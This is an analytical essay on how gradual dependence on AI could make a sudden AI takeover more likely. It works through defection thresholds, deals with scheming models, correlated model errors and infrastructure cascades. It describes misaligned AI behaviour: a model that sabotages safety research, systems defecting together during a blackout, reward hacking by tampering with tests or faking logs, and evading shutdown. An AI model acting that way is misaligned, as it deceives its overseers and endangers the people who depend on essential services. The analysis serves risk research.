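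Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), describes preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one before the balance shifts further, and gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example. An AI system that expects its successors to make it obsolete in six months is also a declining power. So are people, if AI keeps improving, and they may want to switch systems off while they still can. A system that foresees this has a reason to act first. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks to the same mechanism. In Goldstein's account, the rising power can't credibly promise to keep to today's bargain once it is stronger. Rapid shifts in power are the most dangerous because they leave little time to find another solution.

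An AI system that fears being replaced may still not openly revolt. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* includes a story set in 2028 about a misaligned model called CoCo-Q. ("Schemers" are AI systems that secretly work against their developers.) CoCo-Q finds several security holes in its data center, but none would let it keep power for long enough to justify the risk. It mostly does its work, sabotages some safety research, and never tries to take over, but its successor tries and succeeds.

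This kind of sabotage raises $p$ for the successor, which helps CoCo-Q only if the successor shares its goals or chooses to reward it. Redwood Research doubts that an early schemer could count on either. The schemer's developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it would have to do better with its successor while working in secret and with less feedback. A weak misaligned system therefore has few good options, which makes it a promising candidate for a bargain with people.

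### Many systems

Christiano's reversal depends on what happens when many systems fail together, so each system has to consider what the others will do. As another illustration, imagine a hundred systems running a country's essential services. If one defects alone, the chance that people can't recover is 1%, and each additional defector adds a percentage point. A national crisis adds 20 points. With $W = 100$ and $L = 0$, this is how many others have to defect before it pays a given system to join them:

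| | $C = 30$ | $C = 60$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 30 | 60 |
| National crisis | 10 | 40 |

In ordinary times, with $C = 30$, a system that expects everyone else to cooperate will cooperate, and one that expects everyone else to defect will defect. Both patterns are stable. A society could therefore go from complete cooperation to complete defection if the systems' expectations of one another changed, even if their goals stayed the same and their circumstances changed little.

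Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Goldstein uses it to ask whether people and AI systems could agree to limit a war, but it also describes AI systems deciding whether to defect together. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can often solve such problems without talking. When several people each name a number greater than zero, and all win a prize if their answers match, they tend to say 1. That answer is a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone.

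A public shock could signal when to defect. In a nationwide blackout, every system can see that recovery has become harder and can expect the others to have noticed. An unlocked server that only one system knows about might give that system an opportunity, but it wouldn't signal to the other 99 when to defect. The crisis in the table therefore reduces the number of defectors needed and also gives them a shared time to act.

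Systems that descend from the same model may need even less of a signal. Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are very likely to be aligned or misaligned together, and that AI systems can coordinate without exchanging messages by anticipating one another. A copy can predict what the others will do in a blackout by working out what it would do itself. Salib and Goldstein think it best to treat millions of copies as a single decision-maker if they share goals and can coordinate. In that case, the hundred systems would behave like one system with $p$ close to 1.

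But copies of the same model won't necessarily work together. Carlsmith points out that each copy might want power for itself, as clones of a selfish person might. Copies in different jobs also see different things, so the one that runs payments may think the crisis is over while the one that runs the police thinks it has just begun. Systems from different companies are less likely to be misaligned in the same way, and systems with different goals have to share what they win. If sharing cuts $W$ from 100 to 50, the threshold doubles from 0.30 to 0.60, just as it does when people double $C$.

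Carlsmith also asks why AI systems that could make a deal with one another wouldn't prefer to make one with people. If they don't coordinate, each has to go rogue for its own reasons within a fairly short time of the others, because otherwise people can respond to them one by one. A crisis would give people less time to respond, but it isn't obvious that dozens of unrelated systems would all go rogue in the same week.

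### Offering better terms

In Goldstein's theory of war, fighting destroys resources, so both sides could do better by dividing them peacefully. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect to get 40% of the original total by fighting. Both would be better off with any split that gave each more than 40%. Wars still happen when the two sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to honor a deal. Both problems could be worse with AI, because its capabilities change quickly and are hard to measure.

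Salib and Goldstein model the current relationship between people and AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A treaty not to attack wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it.

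They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, as corporations already can. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court would make sure both sides delivered. In their model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but trades can continue indefinitely. An attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, cooperation has earned each side more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. In the threshold model, the prospect of future trade raises $C$.

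That result depends on both sides expecting the game to last. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that someone replaces the AI system, it can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and attacking becomes the better choice again. Contract rights would therefore do little for a system with no protection against replacement. Mutual attack also remains stable in the new game, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labor could stay valuable even if AI systems were better at every task, because the systems' own time might be worth more elsewhere. This is harder to rely on in the slow stage, since people would be losing many of the skills they might have sold.

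Redwood Research proposes narrower deals with early schemers, which have less than about a 1% chance of eventually gaining substantial control. The developer would donate money to a foundation set up to serve the AI system's interests. In return, the system would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report security flaws. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept to the deal. Systems with a good chance of taking over would probably refuse, unless they gained little from more resources.

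Trust is the main obstacle. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AI systems struggle to judge what people tell them, because people control so much of the information the systems receive. A model that admits to being misaligned may also forget the negotiation, while the company remembers it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends looking for deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, rather than making people's long-term promises more believable. But a quick payment doesn't give a system much reason to keep cooperating once it has the money, so this approach suits a single confession better than decades of running a police force.

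*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, tries to make the price affordable. If an AI system values resources in proportion to their quantity and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. The proposal is to train AI systems so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the last, for example by giving them the following value for wealth $w$ in dollars:

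$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

This value can never exceed 1, however much the system owns. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, gets nothing if it fails, and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. Paid over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. If the system were less risk-averse, the price could be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be reasonable for a system that does extremely valuable work.

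On a scale where ruling the universe is worth 100, this system values $394 at about 98. But because it only half believes the promise, $C$ is about 50. Raising the offer to a billion dollars would increase $C$ by one point, while convincing the system that people were 90% likely to pay would bring it to about 88. So the scheme needs little money, but it does need a credible promise. It stops working when a system is more confident of winning than of getting paid, a condition that growing dependence tends to produce.

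Training might also fail to produce the right kind of risk aversion. Developers can test whether a system that learned to be cautious with hundreds of dollars is also cautious with a hundred thousand, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take over. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports that in early experiments on language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. A system that was already scheming could choose the cautious answers until its developers deployed it. A system that was too risk-averse might steal a near-certain $10 rather than wait for a larger but less certain payment.

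Payments also give a system resources that it could use against people. *Risk-Averse AIs* compares small payments to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to the generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine hardly improves their chances in a coup, but it may make them less inclined to attempt one. The comparison is reasonable for payments of 10 cents a day, but less so for extensive property rights. If a bargain doubled $C$ from 30 to 60, but the system bought enough data centers to raise $p$ from 0.20 to 0.65, the bargain would cause a cooperating system to stop cooperating.

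## How could a local failure become one that society cannot recover from?

An automated police system that stops cooperating may at first affect only one city. The sudden stage requires a failure that spreads to other essential systems faster than people can repair them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how this might happen, starting with a shock that AI systems may not have caused.

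### From a local shock to a cascade

Suppose a storm cuts off mobile phones across a region. The police system has only operated when phones were working, so it treats the drop in emergency calls as a quiet night and sends patrols home. It is now outside its *training distribution*, the range of conditions covered by its training, so its good record is a poor guide to what it will do next. Meanwhile, thousands of people try to withdraw cash. This pattern is also new to the banks' fraud-detection system, which freezes the customers' accounts. Lorry drivers can't pay for fuel, deliveries stop, and the system that orders hospital supplies uses figures that are days out of date.

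The details are invented, but the sequence follows Christiano's cascade, in which each failure pushes more systems outside their training distributions. He expects people to make it worse, both out of fear and because ordinary incentives break down. An engineer who could repair the payment network might stay home if her wages no longer arrive and her family needs food. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a cascade without a large, deliberate effort to rely less on brittle machines, which might be very expensive.

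An influence-seeking system can join the cascade at any point. It might start it, or it might wait for a storm and then stop helping, since a crisis improves its chances of gaining influence. Operators may be unable to tell whether a system has defected or is just confused. This matters because engineers would give a confused system better data and perhaps more time, and a defecting system could use both against them.

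### Orders that nobody carries out

In Christiano's bloodless version, military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. They panic and send other units to enforce it, but those units depend on the same software to authenticate commands, move fuel and assign transport. Influence-seeking systems could also reach this point legally, or by manipulation and deception.

Leaders might not discover until very late that they have lost control of an influence-seeking system, because it will carry out any order that doesn't threaten its position. They could find out only by giving an order that does threaten it, such as an order to shut down, and they rarely have a reason to do that.

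Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on *What failure looks like*, objected that this kind of wording misleads readers into picturing a takeover without robot armies. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by that point, so people in a conflict with AI systems would face military force they could not overcome. He pointed to a Vox article that treated "influence" as skill at persuading people.

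Christiano agreed that the article was mistaken and said he counts control of the military as a central example of influence. He also conceded that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he still considered the ignored order an accurate picture. He expects failure soon after it becomes possible, before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in a clean war. Shulman replied that AI systems would end up controlling the means of coercion either way.

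This exchange shows that the bloodless version assumes a government can't use soldiers to shut the systems down. If soldiers are still human, a government whose software no longer follows its commands can send them to cut the power to a data centre. Automated forces would remove that option. Even a partly automated army might be unable to do it if its soldiers can't get fuel or tell which orders are genuine.

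Shulman also imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control. So even if one country could not recover from a failure, humans might still govern elsewhere.

### Why shared faults matter

Christiano's cascade requires many systems to fail in the same crisis. Suppose that a country relies on 100 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a crisis, and that it can't cope if 30 or more fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is

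$$\sum_{k=30}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{100-k}\approx 1.5\times 10^{-35}$$

This probability is far below one in $10^{30}$. It rises to 1% if all 100 systems instead share one fault that has a 1% chance of appearing. In both cases, an average of one system fails per crisis, and an inspector who tested each system separately would find the same 1% failure rate.

Even a small shared risk accounts for most of the chance that many systems fail together. If each system has a 1% chance of failing, and a tenth of that risk comes from a fault they all share, the chance of losing 30 systems together is still about 0.1%.

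### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Research on language models suggests that buying AI systems from different companies only partly protects against shared faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

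Adding more models may therefore help less than hoped. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on 98.4% of its questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote among the 15 got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

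Some of this agreement has causes other than a shared defect. Some wrong answers are easier to mistake for the right one, for people as well as machines. Forecasters who have the same evidence will also be wrong together whenever something unlikely happens, even if they reason well.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for tempting wrong answers by comparing each pair's agreement, among 38 models, with how often the other models converged on the same wrong answer to the same question. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than this comparison predicts and 1 means the maximum possible. The average score was about 0.14 both for pairs whose answers were similar in meaning and for pairs whose answers were different. The correction may remove too much, however, because it would treat a misconception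 shared by all the models as an ordinary tempting answer.

They also found a better predictor of shared failure than similarity of meaning. They measured how much a compression program could shorten two models' answers by using patterns common to both. The shared-failure score fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most shared patterns to 0.086 for those with the fewest. This suggests a buyer could choose models that fail together less often, though even the most different pairs shared more errors than the comparison predicted.

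Shared mistakes also weaken automated oversight. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same errors. An AI monitor with the same blind spots as a police system would approve the decisions that most needed review.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show mathematically why numbers alone can't solve this. They divide a model's behaviour into a part that moves the whole system towards the truth and a remainder. If $N$ models have remainders with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average remainder is

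$$\frac{(1-\bar\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding models shrinks the first term but does not change the second. In an experiment with seven models and 64 trading scenarios, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were added. The correlation was higher among more capable models, though this trend is tentative because there were only seven models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation.

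Agreement can also be useful. In the same researchers' simulated market, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then used identical commentary to tell every model that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and to trade on the lower figure. In markets made up entirely of language models, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This increase partly reflects obedience to bad instructions, but a false report that reached every system during a real crisis could have a similar effect.

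### One system or many?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think critics of "algorithmic monoculture" are too quick to argue for varied algorithms by analogy with farming, where planting several crops keeps one disease from destroying the whole harvest. They write mainly about hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so if every employer uses the same algorithm, different people may miss out, but about as many find work. A single algorithm may also be easier to inspect and correct. They accept that varied algorithms make better use of information, but argue that one algorithm combining them all could do at least as well, if anyone can build it.

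The argument about jobs doesn't apply to infrastructure, because there is no fixed limit on how many power stations can fail at once. The point about inspection still applies, since engineers can correct a known fault in one widely used system more quickly than similar faults in 100 different ones.

For variety to help, each supplier's share must also be small enough that society can withstand losing it. Suppose two companies each supply 50 of the 100 systems in the country where losing 30 would be a disaster. Each company's systems share a fault that has a 1% chance of appearing. Either fault alone would cause a disaster, so the risk is about 2%, twice the risk with one supplier. If four companies supply 25 systems each, a disaster requires two faults at once, and the risk falls to about 0.06%. This assumes that the companies' faults are independent, which the research on shared errors makes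 doubtful.

Varied systems are possible because many tasks allow several models that are equally accurate but disagree about individual cases. However, standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

It may also be hard to restore variety later. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) combines correlated AI trading with traders' growing dependence on AI in a theoretical model of financial markets. In older models, making traders' information less correlated reduces the risk immediately. Once dependence is added, reversing the correlation no longer reverses the increase in risk. Similarly, a city that bought a second police system could remain at risk if its officers had already forgotten how to compare the two.

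### Three failures that people repaired

Past breakdowns show which parts of this account have already happened. These cases are biased towards recovery, because a society that failed to recover would not have survived to study its own breakdown.

**The 2010 flash crash.** On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in under an hour. The staff of two market regulators investigated in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They traced the crash to an investor who was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the investor used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. (Later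 analysts have disputed how much any single trader caused.)

A safety feature helped the trouble spread to individual shares. *What caused the flash crash?* (The Economist, 2010) reports that automated systems that normally stand ready to buy shares paused, as designed, when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. The Dow Jones index lost another 573 points in five minutes. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that the fall was still too small to trigger the existing market-wide halt.

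A separate five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. People used the firms' own pauses to check their data and decide whether to resume trading, and exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short next time. An influence-seeking trading system could exploit that weakness by selling again whenever trading resumed. If it could also corrupt the price data, people would have nothing reliable to check during the pause.

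On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The update made the software look for a 21st item of data where only 20 existed, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

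Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download a fix. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often one computer at a time. Encrypted machines also needed recovery keys, which some organizations kept on servers that had crashed. Some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike reported that over 97% of the affected software was running again by 25 July, but Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in the first five days.

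This incident most closely resembles the shared fault in the calculation above, since one error reached thousands of organizations that had made their decisions separately. Recovery was slow but straightforward because the faulty file did nothing to prevent its removal. An adversary with the same access could have destroyed the backups and recovery keys first. It could also have chosen which 1% of computers to disable, and disabled a second group while technicians were repairing the first.

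**The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid.** *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the cybersecurity training organization SANS and the electricity industry group E-ISAC, describes how hackers entered the networks of three regional power companies through infected email attachments. They apparently spent more than six months inside, stealing passwords and learning how to operate three different control systems. On 23 December they took over the operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers at at least 27 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other.

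The hackers also tried to obstruct the repairs. They wiped workstations and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. They also set at least one company's backup power supply to cut out and blocked a customer phone line with thousands of fake calls. Power returned within three to six hours because staff travelled to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. SANS praised them, but warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. Two months later, the companies were still running under constraints.

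SANS and E-ISAC suspect that the hackers chose the three companies partly because the companies' systems were automated enough for someone to open many breakers remotely. The companies had also kept enough staff and manual equipment to undo the damage. A country deep in the slow stage would be more automated and would have fewer staff and less manual equipment to recover with.

An influence-seeking system that already ran the grid wouldn't have to steal passwords or spend months learning the controls. It might also assign the repair crews, plan their routes and tell them which lines were safe to touch. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid could damage remote control, but they couldn't send crews to the wrong substation, and they didn't keep trying to regain control after the crews had closed the breakers.

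### Disempowerment spirals

The attack on Ukraine's grid was partly an attack on the companies' ability to respond. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that complex systems often fail this way. In a *disempowerment spiral*, a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it, which allows it to grow and weaken them further. For example, a criminal gang that intimidates witnesses and bribes police officers becomes harder for a city to stop, so the gang can bribe more officers the next year.

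*Disempowerment spirals* distinguishes three capacities that a threat can damage. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do. A police system that hides complaints weakens this capacity. Coordination capacity is the ability to act together, which is difficult if people have lost trust in one another or the phones don't work. Implementation capacity is the means to carry out a plan, such as repair crews, spare parts and vehicles. A telecommunications failure would damage all three at once.

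The damage is usually broad, which leaves people vulnerable to other threats. HIV attacks the immune system, and patients die of infections that would otherwise have been minor. Similarly, a country whose repair crews were busy with a cyberattack might not recover from an ordinary flood.

At some point the spiral passes a critical threshold, after which people can't get the threat under control without outside help. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt stress that this usually happens well before the worst of the damage. For instance, a country might lose a war when it can no longer manufacture weapons, even if its army fights on for another year. One crisis can have several thresholds. In a pandemic, containment might become impossible long before the disease destroys any key institutions.

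A simple model with invented numbers shows where such a threshold could come from. Let $x$ be the share of a country's essential systems that are down. Failures spread from broken systems to working ones, while repair crews depend on the systems that still work. Each day, the share that is down changes by

$$\Delta x = s\,x(1-x) - r(1-x)$$

Here $s$ is how readily failures spread, and $r$ is the share of systems that the crews could restore in a day if everything else worked. The outage shrinks if $x$, the share of systems that are down, is below $r/s$ and grows if it is above. With $s=0.4$ and $r=0.1$, the threshold is 25%. If 20% of systems are down, another 6.4% fail in a day but the crews restore 8%. If 30% are down, another 8.4% fail and the crews restore only 7%, so the outage grows towards complete failure.

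Slow, scattered failures would give the crews time to keep $x$ low, but a shared fault could push the country past the threshold on the first day.

Now suppose that other crews can work entirely by hand, as in Ukraine, and restore 3% of the systems each day no matter how many are down. The threshold rises to about 37%. If they can restore 6%, there is no threshold, and the country eventually recovers from any outage. Manual crews can therefore be worth keeping even if they look slow and expensive in ordinary times, but deskilling could shrink them without affecting any daily statistic.

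Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks take this form. The model doesn't account for threats that make people better at responding, at least at first, as when a small fire persuades a town to buy a fire engine. It also treats every system as equally important, though losing the electricity grid would matter more than losing parking enforcement.

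### Collapse without a hostile AI

Society could collapse beyond recovery even if no AI system sought influence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" path to catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, from an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative path, many smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

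Kasirzadeh's main scenario, set in 2040, combines several problems that people might have survived separately. Fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack infrastructure. Governments watch everyone, and citizens have stopped trusting them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs.

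In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust official information, governments struggle to restore order. Small errors in AI systems grow as conditions become less familiar, disrupting hospitals and communications. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

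Much of this resembles Christiano's cascade, including the systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions and the people who make things worse. But the collapse doesn't have to start with an AI agent that has its own aims. People could launch the cyberattack, using AI as a tool. The trigger could be any sufficiently large shock under Kasirzadeh's definition, so a severe solar storm might also start the collapse.

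The two accounts differ more in why the damage would last. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its long-term prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to rebuild, since most economies recovered within a few years. Sociologically minded critics also dispute how easily societies break down under pressure.

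Christiano has a more specific reason to expect the damage to be permanent, because the influence-seeking systems that survive the crisis can oppose rebuilding. Without them, people might restore the grid in ten years and the banks in twenty, as long as enough of them still knew how. But removing every influence-seeking system would leave Kasirzadeh's scenario almost unchanged, since the distrust, the insecure devices and the fragile markets would still be there when the storm arrived.

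## Does the slow stage make the sudden stage more likely?

Both stages could happen without one causing the other. Better AI makes delegation more attractive and takeover easier, so a society might replace its human police officers and later lose control to AI systems because both follow from the same technical progress. Suppose two countries have AI systems that are equally capable and equally likely to be misaligned. One country has handed its police, payments and power grid to these systems and let its own staff go. The other uses AI just as much, but its people could still run all three by hand. The slow stage makes the sudden stage more likely only if the first country is more likely to suffer a sudden takeover than the second.

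The slow stage probably does make the sudden stage more likely, at least while AI systems aren't strong enough to take over a society that doesn't already depend on them. How much more likely is harder to say, and some critics think misalignment accounts for nearly all of the danger in the scenario and dependence for very little.

### Multiplying the links

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for concern about misaligned AI into six premises. A reader can estimate how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, then multiply the estimates.

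The four links of the two-stage scenario can be treated in the same way. The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society comes to depend on automated systems. If it does, there is a 40% chance that some of those systems seek influence. If they do, there is a 30% chance that they reach a point where defecting looks better than cooperating, and if they defect, a 30% chance that people can't recover. The chance of the whole sequence is

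$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.018$$

or 1.8%. But the last two numbers have to describe a society that already depends on its machines. Someone who arrived at 30% by picturing today's society, with its human officers and grid engineers, would be answering the wrong question. If the right figure for a dependent society is 60% in both cases, the result is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.072$$

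or 7.2%, four times as high.

Suppose the 30% figures are right for the country that kept its staff and the 60% figures for the country that didn't. The first country then faces a 3.6% risk and the second a 14.4% risk. If a society is equally likely to end up in either condition, its overall risk is 9%, and 7.2 points of that come from the possibility that it becomes dependent. Preventing dependence would still leave a 3.6% risk, because a society with plenty of human staff can also lose control of its AI.

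The 40% chance of influence-seeking could change too. Governments and companies hand over more work to systems that have proved reliable, so a society that depends on AI may be one in which alignment went fairly well. If the chance were 10% in such a society, the product would be $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6$, which is 1.8% again. The chance would be lower because people had become dependent mostly where it was safer to do so, not because dependence made them safer. A good record is also weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, since an influence-seeking system would try to have one.

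Published estimates don't settle any of these numbers. In a 2021 survey, researchers narrowly rated Christiano's Part I the most plausible of several accounts of AI catastrophe. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because it came before ChatGPT and before companies had AI agents to delegate to. Ranking scenarios also can't show whether one leads to another, and respondents may have overrated Part I because its resemblance to ordinary life makes it easy to believe. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano put the outcomes he described at "tens of percent" rather than very likely. That rough figure is for takeover through misalignment overall and doesn't separate out how much dependence contributes.

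### What dependence does to training

Most of the case for the link between the two stages is that dependence makes defection more likely to succeed, as in the threshold model. Christiano's talk also contains an argument that dependence makes influence-seeking systems more likely to arise.

He pictures a world where AI systems design factories, write most code, handle litigation and make most trades, and few people understand the most important fields. People who don't understand a field can't judge an AI system's decision by examining it, so they have to let the system act, measure what happens and reward it if they like the result. As people understand less, they therefore train AI more on outcomes.

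A system trained this way can earn a high reward by doing good work or by corrupting the measurement. Christiano describes ways of corrupting it that range from mild to extreme. In a mild case, the system flatters the person who rates it. It might also write code that interferes with the tests of that code, or create false logs that hide its errors. In a more serious case, it might compromise a server so that anyone who investigates sees nothing wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems together disempower humanity, and nobody can later lower their scores.

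Christiano doesn't expect systems to move steadily along this range, because the intermediate steps would lower their reward. If a system wrecks a server, people notice and give it a low reward. After enough of these corrections, it might learn not to misbehave at all, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody will be able to correct it afterwards. Both policies avoid the low reward, and he says it is unclear which one training would produce.

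Fixing small failures in the slow stage could therefore favour systems that wait for a large opportunity. The country that kept its human officers would have some protection against this, because an experienced detective can read a case file and recognise a bad arrest, whatever its effect on the number of complaints. So the two countries might not stay equally likely to have misaligned systems for long.

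This part of the argument is speculative, as Christiano acknowledges. He expects that if the problem is real, clear experimental evidence will probably appear in advance. The models that broke rules to finish cybersecurity challenges fit the milder end of the range he describes, since they used forbidden methods to get a measured result. Their behaviour doesn't show that punishing such rule-breaking teaches a model to wait for something bigger.

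Christiano also points out that people depend on AI systems in his optimistic futures. There, too, the systems could eventually take over if they all acted together, and good AI systems keep bad ones in check. But people don't let this happen until they have good reason to think the systems wouldn't try to take over. Dependence makes society vulnerable in both cases, and the systems' aims determine what happens next.

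### A comparison with racing

One co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment was interested in the subject partly because it seems to raise the risk of takeover, much as racing between AI developers does, but in a more general way. The paper itself mostly leaves takeover aside. Its conference version, *Position* (2025), contrasts gradual disempowerment with abrupt takeover, which could easily lead readers to think the two are alternatives. The co-author later wrote, in reply to a critic, that the paper hadn't covered much about how they relate.

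A company racing to release before its rival might cut its safety testing from six months to six weeks. That leaves less time to notice whether an AI system has bad aims, and makes the company more likely to deploy one that does, even though the shorter testing doesn't give the system any new aims. The slow stage could have the same effect outside AI companies. A bank might stop having people check large transfers, a regulator might let software read the inspection reports, and a mayor might put off a shutdown until after the election. Each decision removes a safeguard that would otherwise have to fail before a takeover could succeed.

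On this view, the slow stage is a risk factor for a takeover, as smoking is for heart disease. It can make a takeover more likely without being necessary or sufficient for one, and it can do harm before it is complete.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, divides the problem into two phases in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, in Phase 2 they have to find a stable arrangement that stops them from voluntarily handing everything to AI. This reverses Christiano's order, since the sudden danger comes first and people face the gradual one only if they survive it.

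A commenter on Mowshowitz's article liked the division into phases but worried that readers would take it as a timetable, because parts of Phase 2 already complicate Phase 1. In the commenter's view, some people feel patriotic about AI and want their country to win as fast as possible, and some of those closest to its development partly delude themselves about how much control they have over it. If this is right, people's declining control over their own institutions could make careful alignment work harder, and so raise the risk of takeover, years before anyone relies on AI for electricity. But this is an impression of how AI companies and governments behave, and the effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary racing, which would happen even if no one ever came to depend on AI.

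### Three protections

The critic the co-author was replying to accepted that institutions serve people partly because they need human work, but expected the result to be either power concentrated among a few people or a plain case of misalignment. The critic also named three protections that should stop society as a whole from losing control.

The first is basic honesty. AI systems will probably be aligned well enough that developers who want to can prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements, perhaps with other AI systems policing them. The second is that no powerful society will give AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it is fairly confident that they are aligned. The third is that no world war becomes so severe that risking humanity's destruction seems sensible. As long as these conditions hold, owners know what their AI systems are doing, politicians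 can replace a system that has obviously bad results, and people can choose which culture to consume.

The critic wasn't very confident that AI systems would be honest, and estimated roughly a 20% chance that systems able to replace human workers would scheme against their developers and a 10% chance that they would lie or tamper badly even without scheming. If the second figure applies whenever the systems don't scheme, the chance that they would be dishonest in one of these ways is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 28%.

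The co-author agreed that developers could probably prevent blatant lying but didn't think this mattered much, because companies do a lot of harm through ruthless optimization without telling an outright lie. The co-author also didn't think the argument required a world war, though the prospect of one might create bad incentives. The main disagreement was over rights. Legislatures may never grant AI systems any, but competition will push people to give them decision-making power anyway, and the co-author expected this protection to fail first. Another participant added that an AI system wouldn't need rights of its own if it found a person willing to lend it a bank account and a legal identity.

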